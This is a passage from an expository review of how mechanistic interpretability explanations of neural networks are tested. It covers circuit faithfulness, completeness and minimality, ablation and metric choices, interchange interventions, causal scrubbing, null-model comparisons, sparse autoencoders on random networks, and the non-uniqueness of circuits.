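The last criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components in the circuit such that removing v as well makes a clear difference:

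|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| should be large for some K

The definition needs K because a circuit can contain redundant parts. If the circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, removing part of C₁ changes nothing unless C₂ is also removed.

Every head in the published circuit passed the minimality test, though for some the difference was only about 1% of the original logit difference. The results for completeness were mixed. When the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model still performed similarly. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, they found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

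They also tested a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler one. But random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

The explanation also suggested a way to cause errors in the model. If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

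### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They had expected the circuit to fail, since these heads write the answer, but other heads that normally contribute little made up for most of the loss. The team identified eight of these "backup name movers". Four closely resembled the original name movers, while others behaved quite differently before the ablation.

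This kind of self-repair makes ablation misleading. Suppose head A normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.9 if A is missing. Ablating A lowers the total by only 0.1, so A looks almost irrelevant even though it supplies most of the logit difference in every normal run.

One remedy is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced. It changes what A sends directly to the output while the other heads keep their original activations, so the backup cannot respond. In the invented example, path patching would give an effect of 2.0. Both figures are correct. The 2.0 measures what A contributes in a normal run, and the 0.1 measures how much the network depends on having A. A researcher who reports that a head "matters" should specify which they mean.

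Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. They did not test this. Finding backups requires removing components in groups, as the completeness test does. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only test a sample.

### How the ablation and the metric change the score

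A raw gap of 0.46 is hard to compare across models and tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, use a normalised score:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen metric, such as the logit difference, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network. For example, if the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.6 and the fully ablated network 0.4, then f = 3.2 / 3.6, or about 0.89.

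The next table shows how this invented result could change even though the circuit stays the same. The second row uses different replacement values for the ablated parts. The third uses the original runs but converts the logit differences into the probability of the right name out of the two names.

| Method | Full model | Circuit | Everything ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ablation, logit difference | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
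| Different ablation, logit difference | 4.0 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 0.67 |
| Original ablation, probability | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.599 | 0.98 |

Probability gives a higher score because it barely rises once a model is nearly certain, which hides the difference between 3.6 and 4.0.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the 4.0 is an average over two prompts. The full model scores 6.0 on the first and 2.0 on the second, the circuit scores 4.2 and 3.0, and the ablated network scores 0.4 on both. Averaging first and then dividing gives 0.89 again. Scoring each prompt separately gives 0.68 and 1.63, which average 1.15. The separate scores show that the circuit is too weak on the first prompt and too strong on the second, which can't be seen from the 0.89.

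Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such choices have large effects in practice. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method of ablation. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit using several methods. Scores rose when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. Scores fell when they took replacement values from single sentences instead of averages, or when they ablated components at every position in the text.

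The circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100% depending on the method, compared with the published 87%. The method that best matched the original claim, which was about particular connections at particular positions, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Results also varied between sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's worst-case score as well as its average.

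Some of this variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Setting a component's output to zero deletes everything it carries, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what differs between the sentences. Zeros are therefore suited to explaining why GPT-2 produces a name at all, and averages to explaining why it picks Mary over John. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the task's definition, so a circuit can be the best one only for a particular choice of ablation.

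Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about activation patching. They corrupted a prompt, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought back the right answer. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they compared corrupting it by adding random noise to the landmark's name with corrupting it by swapping the name for "The Colosseum".

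With noise, GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, appeared to recall facts mainly in blocks around layer 16. With swapped names, the peak around that layer was far less clear. Across several settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names. The noise may put the network into states that never occurred in training. In the indirect-object task, the name movers normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. After the team added noise to the repeated name, the name movers split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26% and 21%.

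The choice of metric also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found. After a swap, the model gave the right name a probability of only 3%, so a head that works against the right name could lower this by at most three percentage points. They found both heads known to do this when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability. They recommend swapping names and using logit differences where possible. They do not dismiss all results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did.

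Later work has found similar problems with the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits found on one type of sentence and tested on another. One circuit in GPT-2, found on sentences about two people, scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The order of the names also mattered. A circuit found on sentences with the names in the order ABBA scored −0.12 on those sentences but 0.20 on sentences with the order BABA.

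*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces informal judgements with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The researchers applied the tests to six published circuits. One, which completes the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. In two others, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model, so the explanation did not need those connections.

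### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

A faithfulness score can show that a set of heads is enough to produce a behaviour, but not what the heads compute. To test that, researchers write the explanation as a short algorithm with named intermediate values and check whether the network responds to changes in the same way. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. According to the proposed algorithm, the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The researcher suspects that the activations at some location L hold S, and proceeds as follows:

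1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), for which it returns 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they hold 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Work out what the algorithm returns for (1, 2, 3) if S is changed to 9. The answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at L with the saved ones.
5. Check whether the network returns 12.

Step 4 is an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

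τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the whole network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

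*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own block of units. The blocks cannot overlap, but some units may belong to no block.

The choice of inputs determines what the test can rule out. The pair above cannot distinguish a location that holds x + y from one that holds y + z, because the second would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6). If the saved activations come from (4, 5, 9) instead, a location that holds x + y would still give 12, but one that holds y + z would give 15, and one that holds only x would give 9.

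Even if the network always returns the predicted sum, it may not have added x and y by the time it reaches L. If L stores the two numbers separately and a later layer adds them, every prediction will still be correct. To find out, a researcher has to replace x or y alone. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares five hypotheses for a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. At a given layer, the model may have added none of them, one of the three possible pairs, or all three.

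Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the intervention / all pairs tested

If the network returns the predicted sum for 930 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 93%. Whether a score is good depends on the pairs. Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. With random pairs, replacing the carried digit should leave the answer unchanged about half the time, so a location that has nothing to do with carrying would score about 50%. They therefore also included pairs for which the answer has to change.

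Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to a harder task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every" and "no". A model based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test questions right, and its internal structure partly matched a logical algorithm for the task. A simpler network that got 46% right showed no such match.

### Causal scrubbing

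An interchange intervention checks that the output changes when it should according to the algorithm, while causal scrubbing checks that the output stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed causal scrubbing, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, for hypotheses about what information is present in every part of a model and how the model combines it.

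Suppose the explanation of the adding network is that L matters only because it holds x + y. When the network runs on (1, 2, 3), a researcher can replace the activations at L with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 7). The network should still return 6. If L also held information about z and the network used it, the 7 would change the answer.

An interchange test on L leaves the rest of the network alone. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and it can use activations from any input to do so. The explanation therefore has to be right about both what matters and what doesn't. Researchers usually report how much of its original performance the model keeps after the replacements.

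A vague explanation can score well, so a high score is not enough. The explanation "the output depends on everything in the input" gets a perfect score because it allows only replacements from identical inputs, which change nothing. Researchers therefore have to consider how many replacements an explanation allows as well as its score. The method also takes a lot of computation. In its strict form it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes applying the method to two small models, one that continues repeated sequences in text and one that checks whether brackets are balanced.

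### What happens if any map is allowed

In a real network, the sum x + y may be spread across many units that also do other things. Researchers therefore often train a reversible map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, then convert the result back. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map to maximise the IIA. Its original version allows only linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations.

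A more flexible map can change which algorithm the network appears to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with four binary inputs, where the task is to decide whether "a₁ equals a₂" and "a₃ equals a₄" have the same truth value. One algorithm works out both equalities and compares them. Another works out the first equality and the final answer, but not the second equality. The first equality and the final answer together determine the second, so a reversible map can turn one algorithm's variables into the other's. Whether a network "computes the second equality" therefore depends on which maps are allowed.

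Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the maps can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
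- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which set values that the network or the algorithm could reach by running on real inputs. It assumes that no layer loses information, so a complex enough map can identify exactly which input produced an activation. It also assumes that every output is reachable, so the map can then produce an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect match gives no information about the network.

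The team also compared linear maps with flexible non-linear ones on a version of the equality task. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, which could suggest that the equalities are harder to find there. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but the most complex maps also reached an IIA of more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

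The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. Only the two larger models learned the task. With non-linear maps, the IIA reached 100% for untrained versions of all the models. During training, the largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps, but its match to the algorithm was nearly perfect from the start.

On the equality task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first input scored only about 50% with every type of map. The team thinks their maps were too small for it. Even when a map is proven to exist, training may not find it. The learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training.

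The obvious fix is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, as it should, but it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further by requiring linear maps that cannot make any activation larger, so they cannot magnify a faint signal.

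The assumption these restrictions make about how networks store information is sometimes wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear test would miss these concepts, while an unrestricted test would find them everywhere. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

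Philosophers faced the same problem with an early theory that a physical system carries out a computation if some map links its states to the steps of the computation. Critics argued that such maps are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the best way to explore which maps to allow is through generalisation and prediction. As the failure on unfamiliar names shows, a researcher can choose the type of map in advance, train it on some names and test it on others. The same type of map should also do much worse on an untrained network.

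### Networks whose mechanism is already known

If researchers already know a network's mechanism, they can check whether a method finds it. Miller and colleagues did this with tiny transformers that a program called Tracr builds from written instructions. One of these transformers reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. Three automated methods left out a connection that the answer key included in its circuit. The connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. It therefore belongs in the circuit if ablation sets activations to zero, but not if ablation replaces them with activations from another input, as the three methods did. When the researchers based the answer key on the same kind of ablation as the methods, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

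Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen. They then had each method rank the model's connections by importance, and scored the method by how often it ranked a connection inside the circuit above one outside. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should average 0.5.

They also measured how closely the circuits found in ordinary models reproduce those models' behaviour. They calculated the normalised score f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and averaged its distance from 1 to avoid relying on one arbitrary size. The table compares some results for the model with the known circuit and for GPT-2 small.

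| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating each connection's effect from gradients, in steps between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Training a mask that keeps as few connections as possible | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Estimating each connection's effect from gradients, in steps between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
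| Tracing similar activations, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Ablating each connection and measuring the exact effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The exact method came closest to GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than a random ranking at recovering the known circuit. The team ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may partly explain the poor recovery. It also ablates connections one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination. The method without interventions recovered the known circuit fairly well but matched GPT-2's behaviour poorly. The two tests used different models, only one of which has a known circuit, so the comparison does not settle which method is best. But it is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the true circuit.

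The benchmark also tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, IIA at the best layer was 91% with DAS, 73% with selected individual neurons and 65% with sparse autoencoder features. Across the tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains its features on the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without using the algorithm.

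Nobody knows the true mechanism in this part of the benchmark. The algorithms are the team's hypotheses, so a low score could mean that the method failed or the hypothesis is wrong. No method found convincing evidence that the models carry the one when they add. The best result for Llama was 65%, and the results for Gemma 2, a smaller model, were no better than chance. The models may add in some other way or store the carried digit non-linearly.

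Entrants in a later competition based on the benchmark improved on these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, for circuits, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects helped. For variables, non-linear maps brought substantial gains. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, those gains could come from better descriptions of the models or from maps that learned the task themselves. The benchmark's private test for the indirect-object task offers some protection against the second possibility, because it uses names and objects that are not in the public data.

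## Ruling out chance findings and rival explanations

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict what was in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will produce about 50 false alarms even when there is nothing to find.

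*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It defines a dead salmon as a case where researchers run their whole analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. For neural networks, the obvious equivalent of the dead fish is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A high score for fit doesn't rule out the problem, since Sutter and colleagues matched algorithms to untrained networks with near-perfect accuracy.

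### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The paper demonstrates the problem on a copy of BERT with random weights. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations at each layer over each sentence. They then tested whether sentiment correlated with the main directions in which these averages varied. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment with some success.

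The correlations are easy to dismiss, because the team deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests and they don't expect the correlations to survive a correction. The probe's success, however, need not be a fluke. Even with random weights, BERT gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a probe can learn which words are typical of bad reviews. That information comes from the words themselves rather than from anything the network has learned to compute.

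The paper distinguishes four types of failure:

- Estimation error: the result would change with a different random seed, dataset or setting, or it is a false alarm from an uncorrected test.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This happens, for example, if a researcher allows only linear features and the network stores the concept non-linearly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
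- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures one estimand and makes a claim about another, for example by citing a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment.

The BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistical methods can deal with estimation error, and researchers can detect misspecification by reporting how much error the best explanation leaves. Comparing the network with null models exposes many mismatches. But none of these methods helps researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well, which is the deeper problem according to the paper.

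### Testing a finding against null models

A null model is a comparison network that lacks the mechanism in question. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Build B null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights B times.
3. Apply the whole method to each null model, including any training of probes or search for circuits, and record the score.
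4. Count the null models that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe is 84% accurate on the trained network, and two of 99 null models reach 84% or more. Then p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the trained network were drawn from the same family as the null models, a p-value this low would occur at most 3% of the time. The 1 added to each count is the trained network itself, so p can never be zero.

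The test is valid for any number of null models, B, but a small B limits how strong the evidence can be. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 null models and about 0.048 for 20. Testing many layers requires more null models. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT can correct for multiple tests by dividing the 5% threshold by 12, but then no layer can pass with fewer than 239 null models.

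Different null models answer different questions, so researchers should report which one they used.

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| Trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input), with random weights elsewhere | Do the later layers add anything to what the embeddings contain? |
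| One block random, the rest trained | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | Are the individual neurons special, or would any set of directions do? |
| A copy saved partway through training | Did the finding appear only once the network could do the task? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method have found a pattern in arbitrary labels? |

A null model can also be useless for a particular method. For example, rotating the activations leaves an ordinary linear probe about as accurate as before, because its weights can rotate to match.

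The team applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. At every layer of the trained BERT, sentiment probes did far better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on the null models. On parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The relevant quantity is therefore how much the trained network adds.

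The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as it read the place's name. Here the null models kept the trained embeddings, which on their own accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers increased it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model predicted the coordinates clearly better than the null models did. Its layers had learned some geography beyond what was in the embeddings, but far less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

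These tests can take little compute. Rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the network, so the approach also works for large models. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used null models to check how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each: the model before training, a version with all its weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a version redrawn the same way except that it kept the trained embeddings.

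They also included a control that should produce no meaningful features. In this control, the trained model received a new random vector in place of each word, so the same word had a different vector every time it occurred.

The team sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature based on the texts that activated it most. The model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On their scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

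In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions did somewhat worse than the trained one. Other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, were also often similar for trained and random versions.

The features differed more than their scores did. One feature from a fully random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is easy to predict when such a feature will be active, but it reveals nothing about what a network has learned. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if the features become more abstract, but stayed low in the random versions. Some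 features of the trained model responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions, which suggests that the autoencoders did find learned concepts, even though the average score didn't show it.

It is not clear why random networks produce so many features that are easy to describe. Experiments with small artificial datasets suggest that random layers preserve the sparse structure of their input and may even increase it, but Heap and colleagues leave the question open.

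Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder normally learns both when each feature is active and which direction in the activations the feature represents. They fixed one of these at random, or let the directions turn only slightly from a random start. In tests on Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predicted their features, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others.

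The editing result is less damning than it looks, because the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, which left considerable room for learning. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to around 0.6, so the test detected some of what training adds.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. They recovered mainly the most common features. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong features.

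### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

A suitable comparison for a circuit is a random set of connections in the same network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses such comparisons alongside three stricter tests. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a given input. Another removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. If it is, the circuit is missing something relevant.

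The remaining strict test checks for unnecessary connections, which requires knowing how much a useless connection affects the score. To measure this, the team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit. A connection in the original circuit should affect the score more than 90% of these presumably useless ones do.

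Two circuits that researchers had built into networks passed all three tests. None of the four circuits discovered in trained transformers passed the test of equivalence to the full model. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and the Python documentation circuit passed only the test for unnecessary connections. Two circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three: the indirect-object circuit and a year circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The team could remove about half of the year circuit's connections without making it less faithful.

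A circuit passes the first two tests if they find no difference or no relationship. A weak test could therefore pass a bad circuit, and the team did not measure how often this would happen.

The comparisons with 100 random circuits were more favourable. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their success was not luck. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This happened when the team replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it.

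### How many explanations pass the usual tests

A circuit can outperform random circuits without being the only good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search for every alternative. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

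They first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that always gave the right output. For each one, they listed the ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every unit consistently with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543.

The number is so large partly because a single unit can be read in different ways. In another XOR network the team describes, one unit has three activation levels, depending on whether neither, one or both inputs are 1. The unit computes "not both" if a researcher puts the cutoff between "one" and "both", and "neither" if the cutoff is between "neither" and "one".

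The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with algorithms and looking for them in the network. One algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1", then checks whether both statements are true. Another computes "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then checks whether either is true. They found 159 ways to match these two algorithms to the main network with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each.

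Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had only one match to an algorithm.

These counts overstate the disagreement. In the XOR network described in detail, four of 56 candidate algorithms passed. Two of the four assign opposite labels to the same two units, so what is "on" in one is "off" in the other. The circuits also had to produce only the right outputs, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably eliminate many of them. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify leaving components out.

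It is uncertain how far the result applies to large models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the team found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

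### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well. One is underspecification, which means the data leave too many options open. It mainly affects methods that predict something from recorded activations, such as probes. Each layer of the standard BERT model has 768 activations per word. With only 300 sentences, infinitely many linear probes can usually separate the positive sentences from the negative ones perfectly, and those probes may classify a new sentence differently. The main remedy is to restrict the explanations allowed, for example by requiring simpler probes.

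Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network, such as ablation. Restricting the explanations doesn't solve it, as the paper shows with a tiny example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals X.

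Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. A preference for small circuits rules out the last, which is the only complete one, and doesn't decide between A and B. Swapping the two units doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

A stricter test of the explanation helps. A circuit that omits a unit implies that changing that unit will have no effect. The next table shows what happens for X = 0 when a researcher sets one of the units to 1.

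| | Normal output | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column. More generally, adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly, but can't increase it. The interventions to add are obvious in this example, but in a large model, the backup pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

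### Does an adequate explanation have to be unique?

Realists believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. If two explanations assign different jobs to the same unit, at least one of them seems wrong. The difference can also matter in practice, because explanations that match on every tested input may differ on new ones. Many researchers seem to assume that only one explanation is correct, and Méloux and colleagues collected examples of papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour.

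Realists still need evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found that appealing to simplicity did not reduce the candidates to one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

Pragmatists reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict and control the model. This argument came up in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that intervening on a combination of activations can switch on a pathway dormant in normal runs, giving a false picture of the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found with the method still let people predict and manipulate the model.

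Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The rival circuits in the example with A and B, however, make different predictions when someone sets a unit to 1. A pragmatist who only needs to predict normal outputs can use either circuit, but one who plans to edit the network can't treat them as interchangeable. Pragmatists need null models too, because a method can seem useful on a task that a random network would also pass.

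A third position is to claim only what all the surviving explanations share, which applies Joshi and colleagues' idea of an equivalence class. For example, if an autoencoder only has to rebuild the activations, mixing its features in any reversible way and undoing the mixing when rebuilding gives an equally good result. Saying that one feature stands for speech and another for music would then be arbitrary. The labels are justified only if every equally good solution keeps speech and music apart. Realists can accept this as a report of progress so far, and pragmatists can use it to see which predictions are safe.

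The claims that all the surviving explanations share can be quite informative. Méloux and colleagues list 12 ways to match the four successful algorithms to the XOR network they describe in detail. In all 12, the second unit of the first hidden layer tracks whether both inputs are 1, and the first or third unit tracks whether at least one is. A researcher can therefore make both claims without choosing between the algorithms.

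In other cases the surviving explanations share very little. If we test only the normal outputs of the network with units A and B, the three surviving circuits share only the claim that at least one of the units passes the input on. Researchers also can't list every surviving explanation for a large language model, so a claim shared by all the known ones may fail when someone finds another. They can reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with different random seeds, datasets and types of intervention, and by naming the rivals they have not ruled out.

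## Turning an explanation into a proof or a numerical estimate

The tests described so far run a network on a sample of inputs, so an explanation can pass them and still be wrong about inputs nobody tried. Some researchers therefore use explanations to calculate how a network behaves across all its inputs while running it on few or none of them. The result can be a guaranteed bound, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs", or a best estimate without a guarantee. Either way, a researcher can judge the explanation by how accurate the result is and how much computing it saved.

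### Proving how often a small transformer is right

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a tiny transformer with one attention head and no MLP blocks to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They repeated the training 151 times with different random seeds, and the resulting models were right on an average of 99.92% of inputs.

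The model has only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check every one. This brute-force check proves the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but each extra number in the input multiplies the computation required by at least 64.

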